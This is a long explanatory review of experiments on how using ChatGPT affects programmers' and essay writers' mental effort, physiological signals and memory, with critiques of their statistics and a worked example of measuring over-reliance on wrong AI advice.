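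Looking at one task at a time also gives up the main advantage of a crossover. On the first task, the students with ChatGPT and the students without it are different people, about 30 in each group. The published coefficients can be rearranged to follow each group through the session. Here the value for the first task without AI is set to zero:

| Measure and group | First task | Second task | AI minus no AI |
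|---|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha, began without AI | 0 | −0.87 (with AI) | −0.87 |
| Theta/alpha, began with AI | −1.11 (with AI) | −1.03 | −0.08 |
| Blink rate, began without AI | 0 | 0.91 (with AI) | 0.91 |
| Blink rate, began with AI | 0.04 (with AI) | −0.81 | 0.85 |

The theta/alpha result looks weaker when students are split by whether they began with AI. Those who began without it had a lower ratio once they got it, but the ratio barely changed for those who began with AI and then lost it. Perhaps the first 20 minutes without help were unusually taxing because the setting was new. The blink result looks stronger than the paper suggests, because both groups blinked more with AI, and by similar amounts.

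The table also suggests a simple explanation for why each signal "worked" on only one task. Averaged over the session, the students who began without AI had higher values on both measures. They worked without ChatGPT on the first task, which exaggerates a drop in theta/alpha with AI and hides a rise in blinking. They used it on the second task, which does the reverse. One persistent difference between the two groups could therefore produce the pattern, even if AI affected them the same way on both tasks. That difference could be chance, or a lasting effect of having started with or without AI. The design can't separate the two, and the researchers say they can't rule out carry-over between tasks.

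### Is it offloading?

Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs that students were less mentally engaged because they had left writing the code to ChatGPT. Both differences are in the direction this explanation predicts, but there are at least two other plausible explanations.

One possible explanation for the results is that students were doing different things with their eyes and hands. Someone writing Java alone looks back and forth between diagrams and code and types a lot. With ChatGPT, the same person types a request, waits, reads the reply and perhaps pastes code from it. There is less to look at while waiting, and people often blink when they shift their gaze a long way, as from the editor on the left to the chat panel on the right. Typing and eye movements can also leave traces in EEG that cleaning software doesn't fully remove, especially with few electrodes. Typing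 less is a kind of offloading, but the main worry is that programmers stop working out what the program should do, and researchers can't distinguish the two from blinks or EEG.

The researchers collected data that could be used to check whether typing explains the lower theta/alpha ratio with AI. They recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, screens and messages to ChatGPT, labelled moments such as reading the diagrams, and released the keystrokes and other logs. The published tests combine everything a student did in the 20 minutes. Someone could instead compare only the minutes in which students typed at the same rate with and without AI, or only those in which they were reading a diagram. If the ratio were still lower with AI, typing would be an unlikely explanation.

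The other possible explanation is chance. Ten measures on two tasks make 20 comparisons. The blink difference on the second task has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0015, which is still only about 0.03 after the strictest correction, multiplying by 20. The theta/alpha result would not remain significant after that correction. However, the researchers had registered the theta/alpha measure but added blink rate after registration, and no correction can account for the measures they might have chosen instead.

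The effects are also small. AI and task order together explained 2 percent of the variation in theta/alpha. Average fixation duration, which should have fallen if students were working less hard to understand what they saw, was practically the same with and without AI on both tasks. The heart and skin measures didn't differ either, though a study of 34 students could easily have missed a difference.

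The paper concludes that programming with AI is "not a faster version of solo coding" but a different mental activity. It may well be different, but this experiment can't show whether it is faster, because everyone took 20 minutes. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT helped. The paper gives no simple comparison of scores with and without it, and AI did not significantly raise the odds of a high score in any of the models that relate workload to performance. If students got little useful code from ChatGPT, they may have offloaded little, and the small differences would be less surprising.

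### Experience, sweat and workload ratings

The coefficients reported by Burelli and colleagues don't support their firm statement that undergraduates and graduate students responded to AI in the same way. On the first task, the estimated effect of AI on theta/alpha was −2.30 for undergraduates and −0.15 for graduate students. The researchers compared the two groups with AI and, separately, without it, and found no significant difference in either case. They did not directly test whether the effect of AI differed between the groups. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that difference, before any correction.

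This doesn't mean that AI relaxes beginners and leaves experts unmoved. On the second task the estimates swapped round, with a rise of 1.11 for undergraduates and a fall of 0.72 for graduates. Splitting 60 students by education and by AI leaves about 15 in each group, and a few unusual people can move an average of 15 a long way. The sensible conclusion is that the experiment can't say whether experience matters. It also means that the theta/alpha finding rests mostly on 28 undergraduates. (The blink difference on the second task was similar in both groups.)

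The researchers also tested whether students who sweated more, as measured by skin conductance, wrote better or worse code. They divided scores into high and low and looked at three three-minute periods in each task. Early in the task, students working without AI were more likely to get a high score if their overall skin conductance was higher (odds 1.15 times as high per unit), and less likely if their brief skin conductance responses were larger (0.89 times). With AI, neither measure was clearly related to the score. In the middle of the task, higher overall skin conductance was again associated with high scores, but only without AI. At the end, larger and more frequent responses were associated with lower scores, and this relationship did not differ significantly between students working with and without AI.

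One interpretation is that when ChatGPT does part of the work, the quality of the code depends less on the programmer's state. This is plausible, and it would make wristbands less useful for monitoring programmers. But the evidence is shaky. It comes from 34 students at one site, and the separate tests without AI had uncorrected p-values of 0.016 and 0.030. The paper counts 30 high and 30 low scores in total, though 60 students with two programs each should have produced 120. For some other signals, the model showed a significant difference between the two conditions but no significant relation to performance in either.

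The relationship between blinking and performance is even harder to explain by effort alone. Students who blinked more in the middle of the task did worse with AI but better without it. If more blinking means less effort, the students who tried less did better when they wrote the code alone, perhaps because they were skilled enough to find it easy. If so, a low-effort signal can mean either ability or disengagement, and a monitoring system would have to distinguish between them.

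On the NASA-TLX, students who reported high physical demand without AI had about a tenth of the odds of a high score, while with AI the rating had no relation to the score. Programming takes little physical effort, so it is unclear what these students meant. They may have been describing tension, or hurried typing in the last few minutes. The relation between performance and ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration did not differ significantly with and without AI.

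The researchers also conclude that students can still judge their own performance accurately when they use AI. Without AI, students who rated their performance highly had 3.1 times the odds of a high score. In the same model, the figure with AI works out to only about 1.4 times. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.08), but it is too large to support the claim that AI leaves self-assessment intact. The paper doesn't report whether students rated the work as less demanding when they had ChatGPT, which is the most obvious comparison.

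### Fifty-five students in Sydney

The second experiment tested what students learned from the session. For *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) recruited 59 undergraduates who were taking or had recently finished their first programming course at the University of New South Wales. They gave one group ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 and the other group Google with its AI features switched off. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to complete three short C functions, each harder than the last, and could copy anything into the help panel.

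The analysis covers 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with web search. The researchers left out one student who had ChatGPT but never used it, and three who didn't get to the last problem. Two of those three were in the search group and had tried to use Google as if it were a chatbot. The third had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give hints instead of answers, but the conversation went in circles and the student ran out of time on the second problem. Teachers often tell students to use AI in close to this way, so it is unfortunate that the results exclude the one clear attempt at it.

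| Outcome | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Code score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall right after the session | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Average time on the three problems | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

Automatic tests marked the code. The researchers tested recall with ten open questions, some about general programming ideas and some about details of the functions. Three markers scored each answer without knowing which group the student was in. All four differences in scores, recall and ownership were statistically significant after correction.

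The code scores measure assisted performance, and here they seem to reflect mainly ChatGPT's coding ability. In several cases, students with ChatGPT lost marks because they had not given it the full instructions or the starting code.

For one recall question, students had to write down a line of their own submission. Right after the session, 22 of the 26 students in the search group could do so accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 in the ChatGPT group. Seven students in the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with one in the search group.

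The ownership figures may simply reflect who wrote the code. If ChatGPT wrote half of a student's code, the student is about right to claim 45 percent of it. A separate questionnaire about *feelings* of ownership also showed a large gap (2.9 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 4.3 with search), but students could have treated its statements, such as "This is MY code", as questions of fact too. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT students named ChatGPT as an equal or main author of the code.

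### Taken in less, or forgotten faster?

Students with ChatGPT could have remembered less because they learned as much as the others but forgot it faster, or because they never took the material in. The two quizzes help to distinguish these explanations.

The ChatGPT group scored 12 points lower than the search group on the quiz straight after the session and 13 points lower two days later, when the scores were 39 and 52 percent. Faster forgetting alone would not explain this gap, since it was already there at the first quiz. Each group lost only a point or two between quizzes, and a test found no significant difference in forgetting (p = 0.39). Losses were also similar on the question about a line of code. With half credit for partial answers, the search group fell from 90 to 81 percent and the ChatGPT group from 62 to 52.

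The most likely explanation is that the ChatGPT students took in less during the session. The evidence that both groups forget at the same rate is weaker, because there was hardly any forgetting to compare. Both groups answered the same ten questions twice, and trying to recall something helps people remember it later, so the first quiz may have raised scores on the second. Forty-eight hours is also a short gap, and a difference in forgetting might appear after a month, when a student has an exam.

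The bigger issue is that the search group spent almost eight minutes longer on the problems, nearly all of it on the second and third. Three ChatGPT students finished the last one in under a minute. People tend to remember more of what they have looked at for longer, whether or not they thought about it more deeply, and Bergh and Vassar say they can't separate the effect of time from that of deeper thought. They were right not to adjust the recall scores for time, because the shorter time was partly a result of having ChatGPT. A teacher who wonders what happens when students get a chatbot for homework needs to know the whole effect, including the part that comes from finishing early, but testing a theory about mental effort requires separating that part from the rest.

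The averages also combine two kinds of user. Fifteen of the 29 ChatGPT students pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The paper doesn't report recall for each kind. If, hypothetically, the 14 who wrote their own code remembered as much as the search group, the other 15 must have averaged about 30 percent at the first quiz for the whole group to average 41. The 12-point gap between the ChatGPT and search groups might therefore describe neither kind of user. Students also chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT, so weaker ones may have pasted more.

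These results don't show deskilling. The students were novices, the quiz tested their memory of one session's work, and no one had to write a new function without help. There was also no quiz beforehand, so chance differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, although prior programming experience didn't significantly predict scores.

### Effort ratings and pupils that shrank

After each problem, students rated their mental effort and the difficulty of the problem from 1 to 9. The eye tracker recorded pupil size throughout. These are the averages from Bergh and Vassar's models:

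| Measure | Group | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | ChatGPT | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Mental effort | Web search | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Difficulty | ChatGPT | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty | Web search | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Pupil change from baseline (mm) | ChatGPT | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Pupil change from baseline (mm) | Web search | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

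Effort ratings rose less with ChatGPT, a difference that was barely significant after correction (p = 0.047). Difficulty ratings also rose less, but this difference was smaller and not significant. Bergh and Vassar take these results to mean that ChatGPT students noticed the problems getting harder but stayed disengaged. The effort ratings do suggest that they worked less hard, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real difference in perceived difficulty. A simpler reading is that the problems felt somewhat easier with help, so students put in less effort.

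The change in pupil size across the problems did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.10 before correction). Lighting was well controlled, because both help panels had light backgrounds and the researchers kept the screen and room lighting constant. Even so, the lack of a difference is little evidence about effort. Pupils shrank in both groups as the problems got harder and students reported trying harder, although greater effort should widen them. Everyone did the problems in the same order, so any effect of difficulty is mixed up with tiredness, familiarity and the tendency of pupils to shrink over a session. Since pupil size failed to reflect a clear rise in effort, it can't be trusted to detect a subtler difference between ChatGPT and Google.

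The baseline was also unusual. Students spent five minutes retyping code, so that the baseline would include the hand and eye movements of programming. This is a sensible way to account for the effect of typing, but about half of the students rated the copying as at least as much effort as the first problem. A negative number in the table therefore means that pupils were smaller than during a fairly demanding task, not that students were idle.

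The one pupil difference the paper highlights comes from an exploratory comparison (p = 0.04). Between the first and third problems, the ChatGPT students' pupil measurements fell further than the search group's, because the search group had started lower. The paper describes this, not quite accurately, as ChatGPT students having significantly smaller pupils on the third problem, but its table shows both groups at −0.13 mm there.

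Much of the data was also missing. The pupil analysis includes 44 of the 55 students and 118 of 165 possible measurements. The heart analysis has only 53 measurements from 24 students, probably because typing and a loose fit disturbed the sensor on the upper arm. Only 13 students had a usable heart baseline. The researchers call the heart result inconclusive, and the pupil result should be considered inconclusive too.

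### What each design can detect

The experiments differ in what they compare as well as in what they measure.

| | Burelli and colleagues | Bergh and Vassar |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | The same students with and without AI | Two separate groups |
| Alternative to ChatGPT | A static web page | Web search |
| Time | 20 minutes for every program | Up to 30 minutes in total, at the student's own pace |
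| Memory test | None | Right afterwards and after 48 hours |

A crossover, which compares each student with themselves, is better at detecting small differences in bodily signals. With 60 students, it has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.36 standard deviations. With separate groups the size of those in Sydney, the difference has to be about 0.76 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. When Burelli and colleagues analyzed each task separately, they were comparing two groups of about 30, so their experiment was about as insensitive to small differences as the one in Sydney.

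The Sydney recall gaps were 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations, about the smallest the experiment could reliably detect. Experiments of this size tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated a difference, so a larger repeat would probably find a gap smaller than 12 points.

For measuring memory, however, separate groups have an advantage. In a crossover, a student who has just written one program with ChatGPT brings something to the next one, such as half-remembered syntax or a habit of asking for help, and this can blur the comparison. That couldn't happen in Sydney, where the groups were separate. The fixed 20 minutes in Bari and Copenhagen kept students with ChatGPT from finishing early and so seeing less of the material. If those students had also taken a recall quiz, it would have been much easier to tell the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of time.

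Neither experiment measured over-reliance, because the researchers didn't plant wrong answers. A Sydney student who pasted in a working function and got full marks had accepted a correct answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether that student would have noticed a faulty one. Each experiment also lasted a single session, so neither could show a skill declining over time.

A modest change to the Sydney experiment would settle its main uncertainty, which is whether the gap in quiz scores came from the difference in time spent on the code. Researchers could keep the ChatGPT students at the screen with their finished code until they had spent as long on it as the search group, and then give everyone the quiz. If the gap disappeared, time was the cause. If most of it remained, there would be a much stronger case that ChatGPT made students think less about the code, whatever the pupil measurements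 showed.

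## The brain-recording study of essay writing

In the best-known experiment on mental effort during AI use, people wrote essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, reported that people who wrote with ChatGPT had weaker "connectivity" between parts of the brain than people who wrote alone. At the end of the four-month study, the researchers took ChatGPT away from some of the people who had been using it, which neither programming experiment did. The study drew heavy press coverage, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into it.

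### Three groups and a switch

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited 54 people from several neighbouring universities and put 18 in each of three groups. One group wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the last with no tool. Participants wrote in three sessions and stayed in the same group throughout. The researchers interviewed them after each session. Human teachers and a specially built AI "judge" scored the essays.

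In the fourth session, the ChatGPT users wrote without a tool and the no-tool writers got ChatGPT. Only 18 people completed it.

| Group | Sessions 1 to 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | No tool |
| Search engine | Search engine | Not part of the switch |
| No tool | No tool | ChatGPT |

### What connectivity means

Connectivity, unlike the theta/alpha ratio, describes how the signals at different electrodes relate to each other. Suppose one electrode is at the front of Maria's head and another is at the back. If software can predict the back signal better from both electrodes' recent signals than from the back electrode's alone, it counts this as a connection from front to back. It can also test the other direction, and it repeats the calculation for theta, alpha and the faster beta waves (about 13 to 30 per second). A cap with 32 electrodes has 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs.

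A connection in this sense is a statistical relationship between the signals at two electrodes, and it doesn't show that one brain area is sending signals to another. Both electrodes may be picking up the same source, because voltage spreads as it passes through the skull and scalp, or a deeper area may be influencing both signals.

It is also unclear whether stronger connectivity means more thinking. In the main critique of the study, *Commentary on Kosmyna, N., Hauptmann, E., Yuan, Y. T., Situ, J*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that differences in theta and alpha connectivity could come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or a lack of motivation.

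The groups also spent their time differently, with people working alone probably typing more and people with ChatGPT probably reading more, as in the programming experiments. The study's web page, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists as a limitation that the researchers didn't divide the task into stages such as coming up with ideas and writing. The comparison between groups is therefore partly a comparison between typing and reading. Those activities could produce different connectivity even if they were equally hard, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove that difference.

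### What the researchers found

The no-tool group had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, the search group was in the middle, and the ChatGPT group had the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that brain activity "scaled down" as people got more outside help.

In the interviews, the researchers asked people to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse than the search and no-tool groups, which did about equally well (p = 1, according to Stanković and colleagues). The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. The no-tool writers felt the most, and the search group was closer to them than to the ChatGPT users.

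In all three groups, essays within the same group resembled one another in topics, phrases and the names they mentioned, so the similarity doesn't show that only ChatGPT makes people write alike.

After the switch in session 4, the former ChatGPT users had reduced alpha and beta connectivity, which the researchers call a sign of "under-engagement". The former no-tool writers, now using ChatGPT, remembered more of their essays and had brain activity similar to the search group's.

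According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. The web page replaces "behavioral" with "scoring", which suggests that the ChatGPT users' essays were worse. Stanković and colleagues found no strong evidence that ChatGPT harmed performance itself, and asked for a more systematic comparison of the teachers' and the AI judge's scores.

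### The debt in "cognitive debt"

Oertel and colleagues trace the debt metaphor to Ward Cunningham, a software developer who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to borrowing money. The team saves time at first but loses it later, when the code becomes hard to change. Kosmyna and colleagues applied the idea to thinking. In their account, letting ChatGPT do the mental work is convenient at first, but the writer's engagement, memory and learning weaken over time.

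Other researchers have since extended the term "cognitive debt". In a survey of 299 science and engineering students, Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which delegating work makes people less able to do it alone, so they delegate more. Storey uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software. The two problems could easily occur separately, since a team might lose track of how its program works even if every member codes as well as ever.

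For the debt metaphor to mean more than "low engagement", the harm must grow with repeated use and persist when the AI is gone. Sessions 1 to 3 can't show whether it persists, because the ChatGPT group always had ChatGPT. Someone who concentrates less while getting help may go back to normal as soon as the help stops, which would not be a debt. Nearly all the evidence for a debt therefore has to come from the fourth session.

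### Fifty-four people and up to 1,000 tests

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. Many researchers accept an 80 percent chance, but that would still require about 100 participants. With 54, the study had roughly a 50 percent chance.

A small sample can be enough to detect a very large difference between groups. With 18 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.96 standard deviations. The quoting result could well be that large. The small sample is a more serious problem for the brain recordings, where the researchers made a great many comparisons and could have found some differences by chance.

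Stanković and colleagues infer from the paper's description that the researchers ran a separate analysis of variance (a standard test of whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain) for each pair of electrodes, up to a limit of 1,000. The paper doesn't make clear how the researchers chose the 1,000 pairs, and it reports follow-up comparisons between particular groups or sessions instead of the results of those tests.

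When a study has low power and runs many tests, a large share of its significant results can be false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 connections really differ between groups and the other 900 don't. A study with a 50 percent chance of detecting each real difference finds 50 of them. At the usual 5 percent threshold, it also produces about 45 false positives, so nearly half of its significant results are false. With a 95 percent chance of detection, it would find 95 real differences alongside the same 45 false positives.

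Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove most of the false positives. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they controlled the false discovery rate "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they don't state which tests they corrected together or what rate they allowed. Stanković and colleagues are also suspicious because the paper compares its p-values only with 0.05. That is the right threshold if software has already adjusted the p-values, but readers can't tell whether it has.

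The false positives also may not cancel out. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so a few people with unusual recordings in one group can make dozens of connections differ between the groups in the same direction. A long list of significant connections may therefore contain far less independent evidence than the number of connections suggests.

Some difference in connectivity is probably real, because typing an essay and reading one from a chatbot are different activities. But no particular connection in the paper deserves much confidence until the researchers report all the tests they ran and how they corrected for multiple comparisons.

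### A group can have fewer "connections" and more connectivity

Kosmyna and colleagues often compare the groups by counting significant connections. As Stanković and colleagues explain, a "significant connection" in the paper is one that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. The count doesn't measure how strong a group's connections are overall. An invented example with three pairs of electrodes shows how far the two can diverge:

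| Connection | Strength with no tool | Strength with ChatGPT | Counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front to back | 0.30 | 0.20 | No tool |
| Back to front | 0.28 | 0.19 | No tool |
| Left to right | 0.20 | 0.60 | ChatGPT |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.99 | |

If all three differences are significant, the no-tool group has the higher count, two to one, even though the ChatGPT group has more connectivity in total. A connection that is very strong in both groups doesn't count for either. Stanković and colleagues would have preferred the paper to report effect sizes, which show how large each difference is, instead of dividing connections into "significant" and "highly significant".

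Stanković and colleagues found more significant connections in the beta band for the ChatGPT group than for the no-tool group. This contradicts the study's claim that writing without help produced stronger connectivity in every band it measured. They also note that the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands.

The ranking, with no tool at the top and ChatGPT at the bottom, therefore doesn't hold across the brain data as a whole. It may hold in the theta and upper alpha bands, where the paper reports the biggest differences.

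### People can't quote what they didn't write

The quoting result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the EEG analysis. It also fits the Sydney result, in which students who had used ChatGPT were less able to write down a line of their own code.

But the explanation may be mundane. If ChatGPT composed a sentence and the writer pasted it in, the writer never had to find the words, and failing to recite them minutes later is unremarkable. The equal scores of the other two groups support this explanation. People with a search engine got outside help too, but they still had to write their own sentences, and they could quote them as well as people who had no help at all. If any delegation to a tool created a debt, the search group should have done somewhat worse. (With only 18 people per group, a small difference could have gone unnoticed.)

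Stanković and colleagues raise several other doubts about quoting as a measure. ChatGPT may write more complicated sentences, which are harder to remember word for word. The study's researchers don't explain in enough detail how they decided that a quotation matched the essay. And reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. The researchers asked people about their arguments in the interviews, which would have been more informative, but didn't report the answers.

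The ownership result also holds only in a limited sense. Participants were asked about authorship and, like the Sydney students, may simply have reported accurately who wrote what. Kosmyna and colleagues go further and describe a "diminished sense of cognitive agency", roughly a weaker feeling of being in charge of one's own thinking. Stanković and colleagues object that the interviews did not measure this.

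In the first session, the no-tool group reported lower satisfaction with their essays than both other groups. Their ratings rose later but never reached the search group's level. The paper's discussion is inconsistent with these data because it describes the no-tool group as more satisfied.

### Why the fourth session can't show a debt

Of the 36 people in the two groups that switched, 18 came back months later to write another essay, and they may have differed from those who didn't. If they were split evenly, nine people switched in each direction. Oertel and colleagues describe all 18 as people who wrote without the tool, but one of the two groups switched to writing with it. With nine people in each group, a difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so the size of any statistically significant difference is likely to be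 exaggerated.

The participants had also seen the prompts before. Stanković and colleagues warn that this familiarity or practice may have helped them, which could account for both main results. The former ChatGPT users had less to work out on a topic they knew, so their brains might have been less active for that reason alone. The former no-tool writers had already thought through the topic and put it in their own words, so if they remembered more this time, they may have been recalling that earlier work.

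Everyone in the fourth session switched conditions, so no group wrote without a tool in all four sessions. To detect a cognitive debt, the researchers needed to compare the former ChatGPT users with such a group, writing about an equally familiar prompt. Even that comparison would mix the effect of using ChatGPT with the effect of practice, since the comparison group would have had three earlier sessions of writing unassisted while their brain activity was recorded, and the former ChatGPT users would have had none. The ChatGPT group also never wrote an unassisted essay at the start, so there is no baseline for telling whether their brain connectivity fell.

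According to Stanković and colleagues, the study's results section reports that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately in session 4 than people who had switched to ChatGPT, while the discussion reports the reverse. The abstract agrees with the discussion. Until the researchers resolve this contradiction, the memory finding from that session shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

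Another chart includes a group labelled as having moved from no tool to a search engine, which doesn't match the study's design. The paper also reports that 55 people completed the experiments but analyses only 54, without explaining who was left out. The missing participant probably matters little, and the wrong label may just be a slip, but the contradiction over quoting affects one of the paper's main conclusions.

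The researchers could have run a better study with the same equipment by recording everyone writing an essay alone before assigning the groups, and again at the end on a new prompt. If the ChatGPT group had fallen behind by more than their missed practice could explain, "debt" would be a reasonable name for the gap. The fourth session justifies running that experiment but supports few conclusions on its own.

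### What the authors claim now

Kosmyna and colleagues have been more careful outside the paper. On the study's web page, they call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution. They add that the results come from ChatGPT and one kind of essay task, and may not apply to other models or other work. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, written for journalists, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) reject the idea that the study shows AI making people "dumber". They ask reporters not to write of "brain rot", "damage" or "passivity", or even to say that AI use had a negative impact.

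That last request is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes ChatGPT users as consistently underperforming, and with its title, which refers to an accumulation of debt. A journalist who reported a negative effect would be summarising the paper fairly.

The MIT Media Lab's publication page lists *Your Brain on ChatGPT* as a preprint. When the authors wrote the FAQ, peer review had just begun, and they expected that it could take four months to two years. They had also already collected data for a follow-up on "vibe coding", in which people program mainly by describing what they want to an AI. The Sydney recall test partially replicates the quoting result with a different task, but it does not measure brain connectivity.

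### A larger trial with two main outcomes

A trial at Heidelberg University in Germany addresses a narrower question than the MIT study, and its more disciplined design avoids several of the same problems. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan in detail. The researchers registered the trial in July 2024, almost a year before the MIT preprint appeared, so it isn't a reply to that study.

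The researchers plan to randomly assign 160 students to write one essay of 350 to 600 words with either GPT-4 or a basic text editor. The essay task comes from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Students will have no time limit, though the instructions will suggest 30 minutes. To motivate them, the researchers will tell them that they will get a score ranked against the rest of the "class".

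| | MIT study | Heidelberg trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54, with 18 per group | 160, with about 80 per group |
| Main outcomes | Many connections between electrodes, plus interviews and essay scores | Essay score and average change in pupil size |
| Correction for multiple tests | Unclear | Each main outcome needs p < 0.025 |
| Time pressure | Participants reported it | No time limit |
| Sessions | Three or four over four months | One |

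Naming two main outcomes in advance is the biggest improvement because, with the stricter threshold, it keeps the chance of a false positive on either one to at most 5 percent. The person who analyses the data also won't know which group is which. Every student stays in their assigned group for the analysis, including those who have GPT-4 and ignore it, so the researchers can't compare only keen AI users with everyone else.

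Participants in the MIT study said they were short of time, and Stanković and colleagues suspect that this made them rely on their tools more than they normally would.

Besides pupil size, Chen and colleagues will measure blood flow at the front of the brain with functional near-infrared spectroscopy. A cap shines near-infrared light through the skull, and sensors 3 centimetres away detect the light that returns. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood that doesn't, so the researchers can use two wavelengths to estimate changes in each. When a patch of brain works harder, it usually receives more oxygenated blood within a few seconds. Some of the light passes only through the scalp, so the cap also has sensors 8 millimetres from the light, which record mostly scalp blood flow. The researchers use those readings to correct for scalp blood flow in the other sensors'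 readings.

This gives the researchers a second, quite different signal of effort. If GPT-4 users had smaller pupils, less oxygenated blood at the front of the brain and lower ratings of how hard they had worked, it would be difficult to attribute all three to the screen. Typing is harder to rule out, because students with the text editor will probably type more, and one of the areas under the cap, the supplementary motor area, also helps to plan movements.

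The pupil measure also has familiar problems, here with brightness and movement on the screen. The researchers fix the room lighting so that 320 lux reaches the eyes, and both groups see the same instructions on the left half of the screen. But the right half shows a chat page to one group and a text editor to the other. The 30-second baseline, in which students stare at a cross, doesn't correct for the brightness of those pages or the movement of text as the chatbot answers.

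The sample of 160 students may also be slightly too small to meet the researchers' own target. They chose that number to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in essay scores of 0.45 standard deviations at the 0.05 significance threshold. At the stricter 0.025 threshold they will use, the chance falls to about 72 percent, and raising it back to 80 percent would take roughly 190 students. For pupil size, they had no earlier estimate to work from. They argue that recording each student's pupils throughout the task will help, but thousands of readings from one person only make that person's average more precise and don't reduce the differences between people.

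An automatic system scores the essays from 0 to 6. GPT-4 alone scores about 4 on this kind of task, so if the students using GPT-4 also average 4, they may have added nothing to what the model wrote.

The 2025 publication describes the plan for the trial and contains no results. The results will concern effort and essay quality while the AI is available. Chen and colleagues plan no follow-up, so the trial can't test whether students who used GPT-4 would write a worse essay alone a week later.

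## What happens when the AI is wrong

The programming and essay experiments couldn't measure over-reliance, because they included no AI answers known to be wrong. If a chatbot is always right, someone who checks every answer before accepting it and someone who accepts every answer unread get the same score. Their scores differ only when the AI makes a mistake. Researchers therefore plant errors in the AI's answers, or pick questions they know the AI gets wrong.

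Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two measures correlated only moderately (r = 0.425), so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

### Counting accepted errors

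The simplest measure is the over-reliance rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers the person accepted ÷ wrong AI answers the person received

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 used a version of this measure. Its weakness is that it counts people who would have made the AI's mistake on their own the same as people who gave up a right answer because of the AI.

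Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer each question twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They leave out questions on which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on. Two measures cover the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

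relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that the ideal score is 1 for both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who ignores the AI gets the reverse.

### A 40-question example

Suppose Tom takes a multiple-choice test on housing law. He answers each question, sees the AI's answer, and can then change his own. The AI is right on 30 questions and wrong on 10.

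| AI's advice | Tom's first answer | Questions | What Tom does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 18 | Keeps his answer | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Switches correctly on 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Holds firm on 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Follows the AI on 3 | 0 |

His relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 and his relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. He ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 4 + 3 = 7 of the 10 questions it got wrong, so his over-reliance rate is 70 percent. His score still rises from 24 out of 40 (60 percent) to 29 (72.5 percent), because he corrects nine mistakes and gives up only four right answers.

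Tom would have scored even better, 75 percent, by accepting every answer unread, though his over-reliance rate would then have been 100 percent. If he had always known when to trust the AI and when to trust himself, he would have scored 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. The over-reliance rate therefore shows that Tom is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, but not whether he should listen to it less. This weakness matters more the worse the AI gets. If Tom had the same habits but the AI was right on only 20 of the 40 questions, he would correct six of his mistakes but replace eight right answers with wrong ones, and his score would fall from 60 to 55 percent.

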